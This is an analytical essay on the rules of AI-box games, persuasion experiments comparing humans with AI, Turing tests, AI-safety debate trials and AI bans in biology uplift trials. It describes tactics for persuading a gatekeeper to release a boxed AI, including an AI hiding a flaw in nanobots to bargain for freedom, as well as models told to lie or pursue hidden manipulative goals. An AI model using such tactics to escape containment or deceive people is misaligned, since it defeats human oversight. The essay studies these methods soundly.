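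Gatekeepers can also obstruct the game while paying close attention. *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating all around* describes a Gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, saying that proposed tests were illegal or that they had to check with a colleague first. The AI player, who lost, estimated that this made everything take three times as long and called it a good strategy. The protocol forbids the Gatekeeper from inventing a test's result or making the AI talk to a committee. It doesn't forbid inventing a law against the test, and a colleague consulted offstage is arguably not a committee.

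### Who controls the story

The clause about the cancer cure stops one exploit but seems to allow another. *About the AI-Box experiment (2011)* objected that it lets the AI player win within seconds, because an AI that can produce a cure by saying so can also produce a text that forces this particular Gatekeeper to open the box. A commenter proposed rewording the clause so that the AI can produce only what both players agree it could. A Gatekeeper who thinks no text can control a mind would never agree that the AI could produce such a text.

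The objection is probably wrong about the protocol as written. The AI wins only if the Gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it, and Yudkowsky notes that the Gatekeeper doesn't have to care about the facts the AI player establishes. So even if a text is irresistible within the story, the person playing the Gatekeeper can still resist it. But players have to combine several clauses to see this, and not all of them do.

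A Gatekeeper called Alexei had the same worry in 2013, when preparing to play against Tuxedage. They tried to address it by adding rules, for example that the Gatekeeper had found the AI's computer in the desert, so the AI player couldn't claim that careful engineers had built it. The additions grew into what Tuxedage called "a monstrous web of rules". They gave up and made only one change, letting the Gatekeeper decide what was true in the story. If the AI player argued that 150,000 people died for every day of delay, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died.

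Alexei won after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. Tuxedage, who had put the chance of winning at 90% before the rule change, later called accepting the change a mistake. Alexei came to believe that the AI would have won under the original rules. If so, one sentence about who controls the facts decided the result, but neither player can know this because they played only once.

A backstory can favor one player even when both agree to it. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes winning as the AI under Tuxedage's rules. Before the game, pinkgothic had proposed a backstory in which the AI's builders were competent and trusted the Gatekeeper's judgment completely. A colleague who reviewed the game worried that this encouraged trust in the AI's design. She doubted that it had changed the outcome and counted the game as a win, but she and pinkgothic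 agreed that the rules should supply a neutral setting instead of leaving it to the players.

### Arguments from outside the game

After the early wins, readers of the forum LessWrong suggested that the AI player might have argued that people will take AI risk more seriously if they hear the Gatekeeper released the AI. A Gatekeeper who cares about AI risk might think this worth $10. Readers disagreed about whether the ban on "real-world considerations" forbids this argument.

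Those who thought it did pointed out that it is aimed at the person at the keyboard, not the character, and gives that person a reason to lose that is unrelated to whether releasing the AI would be wise. It is also hard to see how a real AI in a box could use it, since letting that AI out would actually release it, not just teach people about the risk. Such a win would show that some people will lose a small bet for a cause they believe in, which nobody had disputed.

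Others read the clause as covering only benefits and threats that the AI player arranges, and said the publicity would follow no matter who mentioned it. They argued that the experiment tests whether a clever speaker can find an argument the Gatekeeper didn't foresee, and that mentioning the publicity would be one. Since the rules let the Gatekeeper step out of character, they didn't think doing so violated the spirit of the game.

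The wording favors the permissive reading. "Consideration" can mean a reason or something given in exchange, and the rest of the clause fits the second meaning: it refers to "offering" considerations, its examples are payments and thugs, and it ends with a ban on "material stakes". However, the game is supposed to reveal something about confined AIs, which favors the strict reading. A designer who wanted that reading could have explicitly barred the AI player from appealing to the consequences of the game's result.

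Yudkowsky later wrote that he had used no clever trick, hadn't bribed anyone and hadn't violated the spirit of the experiment. This doesn't settle the matter, because someone who considers the publicity argument fair could honestly say the same.

Players have found other borderline cases. One asked whether a novelist playing the AI could offer to reveal the ending of an unfinished book, which would be a gift to both the character and the real reader. Another player compared this to a bribe. The two then disagreed about a later version of the rules, under which the AI may "say anything with no real world repercussions". One thought this banned statements with real-world effects, while the other thought it let the AI player say anything, with no promise or threat binding anyone afterwards. The player who had read it as a ban conceded that the grammar supported the other reading, but adopted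 the ban as a rule for future games.

### What counts as "out"

The AI player who faced the bureaucratic Gatekeeper got some concessions. *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating all around* reports that by the end, the AI had the medical databases of the top 500 US hospitals and round-the-clock video from cell phone users, and the Gatekeeper had released its nanobots into the atmosphere. The players scored this as a win for the Gatekeeper.

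That was correct under the protocol, which counts only a voluntary decision to let the AI go. In the comments, one reader argued that a real AI could have built a hidden danger into the nanobots and then bargained for its freedom. Another doubted that the AI could get such a flaw past the engineers who checked the design. The clause prevents easy AI wins, but it also lets a Gatekeeper "win" after giving away nearly everything the box was supposed to protect.

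Yudkowsky suggested a variant in which the AI can also win with a Trojan horse, and a third-party judge reads the conversation to decide whether that has happened. The judge would also need a definition of what counts. Another AI player offered to let Gatekeepers release pieces of the AI that had no power supply, and realized that a judge could reasonably call that an escape or decide that an AI without electricity hadn't escaped. No Gatekeeper accepted the offer, so nobody had to rule on it.

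### The known results

Yudkowsky reported three more games after 2002, when people began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. He thought these Gatekeepers were more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. The Gatekeeper who released him later wrote of trying not to care about the money because of an interest in his methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

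Tuxedage reports three wins and three losses, but one of the wins was as Gatekeeper. As the AI, Tuxedage won two of five games.

Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a more recent AI win, in which Datawitch let out a housemate called Ra, who played the AI. They departed from the suggested protocol by playing for no money and not announcing the game publicly in advance. Datawitch thought neither change mattered.

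| AI player | Rules | Result for the AI player | Outside check of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | Secrecy and a two-hour minimum | 2 wins | None reported |
| Yudkowsky, later games | Larger stakes | 1 win, 2 losses | None reported |
| Tuxedage | Tuxedage's own in at least three games | 2 wins, 3 losses | Third parties read at least two logs |
| Player facing the "bureaucracy" | Yudkowsky's | 1 loss | None reported |
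| pinkgothic | Tuxedage's | 1 win | Colleague's review and published log |
| Ra | Yudkowsky's, with no stake | 1 win | None reported |

That makes seven AI wins in 13 games, but this is not a reliable success rate, because gatekeepers who win easily have little to write about. In the comments on Datawitch's account, one gatekeeper who had won easily suspected that many similar games had gone unreported. Tuxedage, who had followed the games closely, described AI wins as the exception.

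Even some of the entries depend on how one reads the rules. At the start, pinkgothic told the Gatekeeper that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. By pinkgothic's account, the Gatekeeper hadn't checked the clock and released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes, about two minutes past that deadline. The AI had already lost under the terms stated at the start, but the win stands if the standard protocol applies, because it lets a game continue past the minimum time for as long as the Gatekeeper keeps talking.

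### The Gatekeeper's final say

Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the Gatekeeper has the final say in disagreements about the rules, though the AI player may argue for a different interpretation. This seems a strange choice, because the Gatekeeper is a contestant, usually with money at stake, and could reject any awkward argument as a breach of the rules.

A bias toward the Gatekeeper makes some sense for Yudkowsky's purpose. He wanted to show that a person could talk their way out, and an AI win is more impressive when the Gatekeeper could have disallowed the winning argument but didn't. However, a Gatekeeper win is weaker evidence for outsiders, because it may have depended on a generous ruling.

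This safeguard fails in the most disputed case, where a Gatekeeper has decided to release the AI for the sake of publicity and so has no wish to rule out the publicity argument. The AI player may also lie, manipulate and argue about the protocol, and can therefore try to persuade the Gatekeeper to make a favorable ruling. An outside adjudicator could prevent this, but would have to read the conversation.

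### Secrecy

Under the protocol, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky's reasons are that players needn't fear embarrassment over what they said, and that skeptics can't read the winning argument and claim it would never have worked on them. Skeptics who don't know what happened to the Gatekeeper have less reason to assume they would have resisted.

Datawitch defends the rule on privacy grounds, having told Ra things that were not for publication and would have gone unsaid in front of an audience. A commenter added that a Gatekeeper who expected publication would have a huge incentive to hold out, to avoid becoming known as the person who let the AI out. This is a fair point about measurement, since the prospect of publication changes the conversation.

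Because the chats are secret, nobody outside the game can tell which reading of the rules the players followed. Ron Garret called secret experimental protocols "anathema to science". When commenters on *About the AI-Box experiment* pointed out that the rules forbid real threats, a skeptic answered that without seeing the chat there was no reason to believe anyone had obeyed them. Another commenter replied that a log could be fake too. That is true, but faking a log requires a deliberate lie, while a secret game can mislead people even if both players are honest and understood "real-world considerations" differently from everyone else.

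A reader of Tuxedage's post gave a good reply to the worry about skeptics, writing that it didn't matter whether an argument would work on the person reading it. People can easily admit that it would work on someone else, and one weak Gatekeeper is enough to let an AI out.

Pinkgothic published a log with the Gatekeeper's consent, which allows a small test of Yudkowsky's prediction. One reader responded almost as he had predicted, saying they would never have done what the Gatekeeper did. But the same reader found the log very convincing about what would happen with a real boxed AI, since somebody would let it out. Another reader still felt unable to believe the result but accepted it as real, which they hadn't done for the secret games. The log also lets outsiders notice the missed deadline. The players reconstructed a missing part of the log from memory.

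As a compromise, some players have let a third party read the log. One reader confirmed that Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for a later game with an anonymous Gatekeeper. This is much better than nothing, but each checker relied on their own reading of the rules, and neither said what it was. A commenter on Datawitch's account had the better idea of having the reviewer publicly answer a few specific questions, such as whether the AI player bribed the Gatekeeper and whether the Gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI safety. The answers would show how the players resolved the main ambiguity without exposing anything personal.

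### What the games can show

The games began because people claimed that nothing anyone could say would make them open the box. One genuine counterexample refutes that claim for the person who made it, so a few games can be informative even though they don't show how often persuasion works. The published game is the best candidate for such a counterexample, despite its deadline problem. Evidence from the secret games depends on the players' word and on their unstated reading of the rules.

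The games are much weaker evidence of how well people would guard a real AI. Gatekeepers knew that releasing the AI would harm no one, and some had paid for the experience. But the AI player was human and usually had only a few hours. These differences bias the results in opposite directions, and the games provide no way to measure either effect. A Gatekeeper's win is even weaker evidence, because the AI player may have been unskilled or the Gatekeeper may not have been listening.

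Yudkowsky called the results of the AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence" and let readers decide whether that was better than no evidence.

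## Permitted tactics in persuasion experiments and Turing tests

AI-box players have argued for years about how much a Gatekeeper has to listen. Academic persuasion experiments mostly settle this with software, using a timer that keeps the participant in the chat or a button that lets them leave after two turns. Their rules on tactics are much less complete. Several prominent studies publish no rule on whether human persuaders may lie, even though their main results compare these persuaders with an AI system that had detailed instructions.

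The AI's lead, like uplift, is a difference between two averages. A rule that restricts the human persuaders and the AI unequally shifts the lead in favor of the side it restricts less. Differences in study design seem to matter a lot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between language models and people, but study features such as the model, the topic and whether the exchange was interactive together explained about 82% of the variation between studies.

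### Four studies and their rules

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had 820 Americans debate either another participant or GPT-4. Each person argued a randomly assigned side of a random topic. In some debates, one debater received the opponent's age, politics and other personal details. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds of a person agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without the details, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

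*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz experiment with 1,242 people. Some answered ten two-option questions, and others tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. People in both roles could earn bonuses. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a human.

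*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, persuaders tried to move someone's view of a UK policy on a 100-point scale. AI systems beat randomly recruited online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more than canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

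Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used no human persuaders. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants either talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, or read information cards that also favored one side. The model could change beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded.

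| Study | May persuaders lie? | May they look things up? | May they use AI? | Can the target leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | No published rule | No published ban on web search | No, on pain of exclusion | Timed stages with no stated early exit |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes for the AI, no published rule for humans | No | No, on pain of exclusion | Two-minute minimum per question |
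| Hackenburg and colleagues | No rule in the main text | Yes, beforehand | The platform blocks pasting | Yes, after two turns |
| Akbulut and colleagues | One AI condition forbids deception | No human persuaders | No human persuaders | Five-turn minimum |

### Permission to lie

The difference in published instructions is clearest in the quiz study. Liu and colleagues print Claude's prompt in full but not what the human persuaders read. The prompt told Claude never to reveal which answer it was steering toward, and said it was "okay to provide non-factual information and lie to your partner".

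The human persuaders must have had some idea that lying was acceptable, since they could earn money by getting a partner to choose a wrong answer. Some lied readily. One told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Terrier* and claimed to have read all the letters between Darwin and the captain. But a person with only an incentive to mislead may still hold back, while Claude had explicit permission and an assurance that its partner had consented to the game. A scrupulous persuader could try to satisfy both the assignment and their conscience by saying that the wrong answer "sounds better", which is technically an opinion.

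If human persuaders' scruples about lying contributed to Claude's lead, the lead should be larger when the assigned answer was wrong. It was 10.3 percentage points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones. Two other explanations fit the same pattern. Claude may be better at inventing convincing details, and there was little room for a large lead on right answers because participants paired with humans already chose them 85% of the time. Giving the human persuaders the same permission to lie that Claude received, word for word, would be a fairly easy way to separate scruples from the other two explanations.

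A general ban on lying might also affect AI more than people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Targets were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the target's sense that the persuader had made things up.

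So a persuader who follows an honesty rule gives up some claims and earns little credit for it. These experiments don't show how much AI's lead would shrink under such a rule, because none of them randomly assigned human and AI persuaders to follow one. Google DeepMind's finding that manipulative techniques don't reliably predict success suggests the loss could be modest.

An honesty rule can be vague for an AI model too. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in both AI conditions. In one, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques, and in the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. They define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, so a model that keeps quiet about its goal may comply. But if a participant asks "Are you trying to talk me into this?", the instructions to hide the goal and to avoid deception conflict,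 because answering "no" would be deceptive and answering "yes" would reveal the goal. The model could get around this conflict by changing the subject.

The personalized debates had a smaller problem of this kind. Salvi and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to use its opponent's personal details astutely, but never to mention them or reveal that it knew them. They don't report whether they gave the same instruction to the humans who received such details. A human who opened with "As a Republican in your fifties, you'll agree that..." would probably have put the opponent on guard. Access to the details gave human debaters no measurable advantage, though the researchers note that these debaters had no extra time to read and use them.

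### What persuaders may look up

Both earlier studies told participants that they would be excluded for using generative AI. The quiz rules also banned web search. This ban protects the measurement, because a quiz taker who can search will find the answer. It also limits the human persuaders, who received the correct answer but no other information about it.

The published conversations illustrate the difference. On a question about Edvard Munch, a human persuader correctly recommended *The Scream*. The quiz taker then asked who had painted the other option, and the human admitted not knowing it. Claude told its partner that the other painting wasn't real, and added that *The Scream* had sold for about $120 million. Neither of them searched, but in a closed-book quiz a language model can use what it learned from a huge amount of text, while a person has only what they happen to remember.

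While arguing about the location of New Zealand, Claude suggested that one quiz taker check Google Maps, even though the researchers had banned searching. Claude's prompt doesn't mention the ban, so this was probably an accident. The quiz taker later volunteered that they had only tried to picture the map. If they had looked, the case would have been awkward to adjudicate, because they would have broken the researchers' rule on the advice of a partner the researchers supplied.

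A third of the question pool asked about future events, such as whether a stock price would rise, so nobody could cheat by looking up the answers. When Liu and colleagues left these questions out, Claude's lead only went from 7.6 to 7.8 points. Secret searching on the other questions therefore doesn't seem to explain the overall result, though this evidence is indirect.

Salvi's group chose topics that debaters could argue without research. They excluded the question of whether humans are the main cause of climate change, for example, because a debater would need data. Their published ban covers AI tools and doesn't mention search engines. They discarded debates with clear signs of plagiarism, so copying from a website was risky, but a debater who read a website and paraphrased it could reasonably argue that the rules allowed it.

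Hackenburg and colleagues went furthest in the other direction. Their 56 elite debaters voted on which policies to argue about and averaged eight hours of paid research. In a later experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters were allowed to memorize the AI's best arguments, which was more or less the purpose of the coaching.

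Coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group with the AI conversations from its own experiment. However, the debaters themselves improved by only about one point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so lack of preparation is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The main text doesn't say whether debaters could search the web or read from notes during a conversation. This also matters because prepared arguments were useful only if debaters could get to them in time.

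### Keeping AI out of the human side

A human persuader who secretly consults a chatbot makes the human group more like the AI group, which would usually shrink the AI's measured lead. But trying to remove such people can introduce the opposite error. Salvi and colleagues read every debate by hand and discarded those with clear evidence of AI use. If a reviewer mistakes a fluent, well-organized human for a chatbot, the human group loses one of its better debaters and the AI's lead grows.

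How likely that is depends on what the reviewer counts as clear evidence, which the paper doesn't define. A chatbot's standard opening line left in the text is good evidence, but a polished style isn't. Among quiz takers who had a human persuader and gave an opinion, 51% thought they had been talking to an AI. Researchers can examine a transcript more carefully than a participant in a hurry, though.

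The 2026 experiments used a mechanical rule that required no such judgment. The platform disabled copying and pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Someone could still retype a chatbot's answer from another screen, but only slowly. The researchers acknowledge that the rule also slows down honest people. A debater with eight hours of notes can't paste in a statistic or draft the next point while the other person is writing, though a canvasser who runs text campaigns for a living can normally do both.

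### Speed and length as tactics

Typing quickly was perhaps the most important persuasion tactic, though few people would think it needs a rule. The elite debaters wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI had to write roughly as much as the debaters and take roughly as long. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The models, issues and instruction to persuade by providing information stayed the same.

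The models turned out to be imperfect rule followers. Told to write messages of a certain length, some consistently wrote too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this by changing the requested length every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned data already collected. Suppose E is 54 words and the model has averaged 60 words halfway through data collection. The new target is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words. If the model averages 48 words for the rest of the study, its overall average will be 54. The method matches only averages, so an individual message could still be much longer than a debater's.

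The condition changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The best evidence is the number of checkable claims, which closely tracked persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AI systems. Unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and constrained AI about 12.

Which figure to use for AI's lead depends on the question. For someone worried about chatbots on a messaging app, the unconstrained figure is the relevant one, since no real chatbot has to wait 92 seconds, and the headline that AI out-persuades experts is correct. The constrained figure is better for judging whether AI argues better message for message, and by that measure it roughly ties with coached champions.

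The AI also started with a better strategy. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The 2026 attitude experiments gave the AI that prompt. Human persuaders chose their own approach, and in 71% of conversations they reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. This apparent unfairness to the humans probably isn't the main problem, because their fact-led conversations were no more persuasive than the rest, and the coached debaters had read the AI's prompt.

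### What the targets may do

A persuasion experiment also needs rules for the person being persuaded, which these studies mostly state as numbers. Quiz takers had to wait two minutes before moving on, and the researchers asked both partners to write at least two messages per question. These rules are clear but not hard to evade, because a quiz taker can write "ok" twice and ignore the conversation until the time is up.

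Forcing targets to stay keeps bored and stubborn people in the sample and gives the persuader more time. Letting them leave is closer to real life, where most people do leave, but human and AI persuaders may then lose different kinds of people. In the first two of the 2026 experiments, targets who talked with human persuaders were more likely to drop out before giving their final opinion than targets who talked with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues checked how much this could have distorted the result and found that AI was still more persuasive, even under assumptions unfavorable to it.

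The right to leave may still have put the human debaters at a disadvantage. Conversations with coached debaters lasted 4.7 turns on average, compared with 6.4 for the slowed-down AI, and both moved opinions by about the same amount. As a crude average, the debaters achieved about 2.1 points per turn and the AI about 1.5. A ten-turn minimum might therefore have favored the debaters. But it might also have annoyed the participants, and those who left early may have had no intention of changing their minds.

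More contact doesn't always help the AI. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each further question, while the humans held steady. A one-question quiz would have shown a much larger lead than the ten-question quiz did. Quiz takers seem to have become warier after catching Claude confidently defending something they knew was false.

What targets know at the start could also matter. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and they were warned fairly directly that the advice "may or may not be helpful". They could also earn money for accuracy. Targets in the 2026 experiments had no such incentive, and nobody told them what kind of partner they had. A warning should make both human and AI persuaders less effective, but not necessarily by the same amount. Believing that one's partner is an AI seems to matter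 less than might be expected. Among quiz takers with human partners, those who thought their partner was an AI complied about as often as those who didn't.

The comparison condition has rules too. Google DeepMind's control group read cards, while the other groups had to chat for at least five turns. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message, so some of the difference between Gemini and the cards presumably comes from having a conversation. Comparing Gemini with a human persuader who had the same hidden goal and the same five-turn minimum would show how much is specific to AI, but the experimenters would also have to decide what that person could say.

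### Turing tests without trickery

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which is which. The machine does well if the judge is often wrong. The rules have to cover the judge (or interrogator), the machine and the human witness, who is easy to overlook because their only task is to respond as a human.

The rules of the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, made the machines harder to detect. Each program or person conversed on a single topic. The organizers also told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile", a vague rule that, taken seriously, would have excluded many of the questions most likely to expose a machine. Turing's own sample questions, for example, include a request for a sonnet and a sum with five-digit numbers, which few people put to a stranger in ordinary conversation.

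The topic rule also had a loophole, because the winning program's topic, "whimsical conversation", made almost any non sequitur a relevant reply. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person. Three judges mistook a human witness, an expert on Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know too much.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that these restrictions removed the judge's freedom to ask anything, which is what made Turing's test demanding. He also thought the prize was premature and likely to reward tricks over progress. Hugh Loebner, who funded the prize, replied that nobody had formally run the test before, and that doing so was worthwhile in itself and attracted public interest. Both can be right, since a restricted contest can be a good way to learn how to run a test even if it is a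 poor measure of intelligence. The organizers dropped the topic restriction in 1995.

A 2002 bet has much more careful rules. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each interview the machine and three human witnesses for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three human witnesses. The witnesses are asked to respond in as human a way as they can, and every candidate, human or machine, may invent a life story.

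That last permission matters because a machine that had to be truthful would fail as soon as a judge asked about its childhood, and if only the machine could lie, judges could look for signs of invention. Under the bet's terms, a committee runs the test, with a member for each side and a third they agree on, so neither bettor alone decides what the rules mean. The Gatekeeper in an AI-box game has no such committee to interpret the rules.

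### The human witness's effort

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party format with much shorter conversations. Interrogators chatted with a human witness and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was human. The participants were undergraduates and online workers. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Llama 3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

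Those two high scores depended on the researchers' tactic of telling the models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. Adding the character therefore raised GPT-4.5's score by more than the gap between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 without it.

The human witnesses were supposed to convince the interrogator that they were human, which sets a goal but not a method or a minimum effort. In this format, every win for the machine is a loss for the person, so a witness who considers the task silly, or who is only waiting for the session to end, inflates the machine's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wins 60% of games against witnesses who try hard and 90% against witnesses who barely reply. If a third of the witnesses barely reply, the model scores 70% instead of the 60% it would score if they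 all tried hard.

In a two-party test, a human witness who makes little effort lowers the humans' score but doesn't directly affect the machine's. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), by the same researchers, each interrogator talked with a single witness and then decided whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67%. This format is easier for a machine, however, because interrogators can't compare two witnesses side by side. A reader who looks only at the 54% may also miss that people did better.

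Interrogators in the 2025 test could ask what they liked, and most made small talk. The more accurate ones said something strange or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. The 1991 ban on trickery would have discouraged both methods, so it would probably have pushed the 2025 scores even higher. The result is also weak evidence about Kapor's bet, because its judges get two hours with each candidate, while these interrogators had five minutes for both.

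### Debate rules at OpenAI

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano at OpenAI reported on a debate contest whose rules they had expected to rewrite. They were testing the idea that if two AI systems argued for opposing answers to a hard question, a human judge who couldn't answer it alone could tell which was right. They used human debaters, who could look for weaknesses in the rules before any AI system did. One debater defended the correct answer, often to a physics problem, and the other defended a wrong one.

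*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) describes dishonest debaters who would make a claim with two possible meanings, wait for the honest debater to attack one, and then insist that they had meant the other. The judge saw two people arguing over words and couldn't tell who was at fault.

The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from the time the claim was made, before the opponent knew how the argument would develop. The copy would have to commit to one meaning, so any later change in meaning would be visible. This is simple to arrange for an AI system but awkward for a person, who can't be returned to an earlier state of knowledge.

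Closing that gap exposed a harder problem. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing dishonest arguments made of many plausible steps, with a mistake somewhere that the honest debater couldn't find. Each answer could survive cross-examination, and Barnes and Christiano had no rule that fixed the problem.

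## Bans on AI tools in the control groups of uplift trials

Two 2026 trials tested whether chatbots help beginners do biology that normally takes training, and had very different results. In both, the control group could use the internet but not AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which together model the work of producing a virus. The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology questions and coding problems to solve on a computer. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it.

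Secret AI use in the control group normally shrinks the measured uplift. Zhang's team enforced its ban much more loosely than Hong's team did but found the larger uplift, so cheating by control participants is unlikely to explain the difference. The control rules could still have affected both results in other ways.

### AI inside ordinary software

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. Control participants can also use AI without meaning to, because search engines put AI summaries above their results, Reddit has its own AI answer tool, and word processors offer to finish sentences. What people call AI changes over time, and another practitioner mentioned technology that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI".

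Hong and colleagues dealt with this mainly by supplying Chromebooks and smartphones and blocking all the AI tools they knew of, including search summaries, on both the devices and the network. Participants therefore didn't have to recognize AI to avoid it. This is an advantage because many people in the search experiment described earlier couldn't tell whether they had seen an AI summary.

A blocklist lets through any site the researchers didn't think to block. A participant who found a working chatbot on a laboratory supplier's help page could argue that the researchers had already blocked everything they meant to forbid. A list of approved sites would close this gap but would make a search engine nearly useless.

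Zhang and colleagues left more to the participants. They banned language models in general and told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. This is better than most such instructions because it names a specific problem and gives an action that solves it. But participants had to remember it for every search, on tasks lasting up to 13 hours, and one forgotten click could put an AI answer at the top of the screen. The published rules don't specify whether participants who saw one should report it, abandon the question, or carry on and try to forget what they read. Participants also had to keep notes in Google Docs, and the published rules don't mention AI features in office software.

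Neither method removes AI-written text from the web, such as forum answers copied from a chatbot. Blocking all of it would mean blocking most of the web, and what remained would be a poor model of what an unaided novice can find.

### Help from other people

Hong's team sorted the internet into three categories. Participants could freely use search engines, videos, textbooks and research databases. They could read forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but not post, comment or vote. They couldn't use email, messaging apps or chatrooms. A rule of "no interaction of any kind" is easier to apply than one about which interactions count as asking for help, though it seems overly strict to ban votes, which don't get anyone help.

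These limits were meant to simulate a novice learning laboratory skills without outside help. The AI group got chatbots as well as the control group's internet resources, so a chatbot was apparently the only permitted source in either group that could reply to a question. Outside the trial, a stuck beginner can post on a forum and hear from someone who has done the procedure. Removing that option should make AI look more useful, so it can't easily explain why the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure.

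Zhang's control participants could use standard internet search "and other information sources", which arguably include a friend with a biology degree. The experts in the same study had a clearer rule, which barred help from colleagues as well as language models.

### Outside the laboratory

Hong's participants attended 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, so the supplied devices covered only about 11% of the roughly 1,400 hours in the eight-week study. For the rest, the researchers relied on a written rule that barred both groups from researching or practicing the study topics outside the sessions, and barred the control group from using language models for assistance.

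The ban on home study reinforces the ban on AI, because a control participant who asks ChatGPT about cell culture at home breaks both. But it is unclear exactly what the home study ban covers. Half of the participants came from biological fields, and a student reading for a summer biology course might be breaking it, as might a control participant who talks to a friend from the AI group on the way home. The two groups worked in separate spaces, but both had morning and afternoon sessions, so members of each arrived and left at about the same times.

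The trial also gave control participants a reason to want to use AI. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers gave all participants a four-hour course on using language models. This made their starting skills more equal, but it also taught half of them to use tools that they then had to avoid for eight weeks. Between weeks 2 and 8, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped, so the apparent reward for cheating grew for control participants.

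### Pay and the motive to cheat

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that control participants might have used chatbots outside the study's platform. Their main reassurance is that most people doing the written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus, so they had "little to no incentive to cheat". The pay was $28 an hour for written tasks and $50 for coding.

This is a decent argument, but it covers most of the ten people who did written tasks and none of the 47 who did coding. Participants can also have reasons other than money to cheat. One of the ten had a degree in film, and someone with that background might welcome a shortcut through 90 minutes of virology. Staff may also want to look capable in front of their employer.

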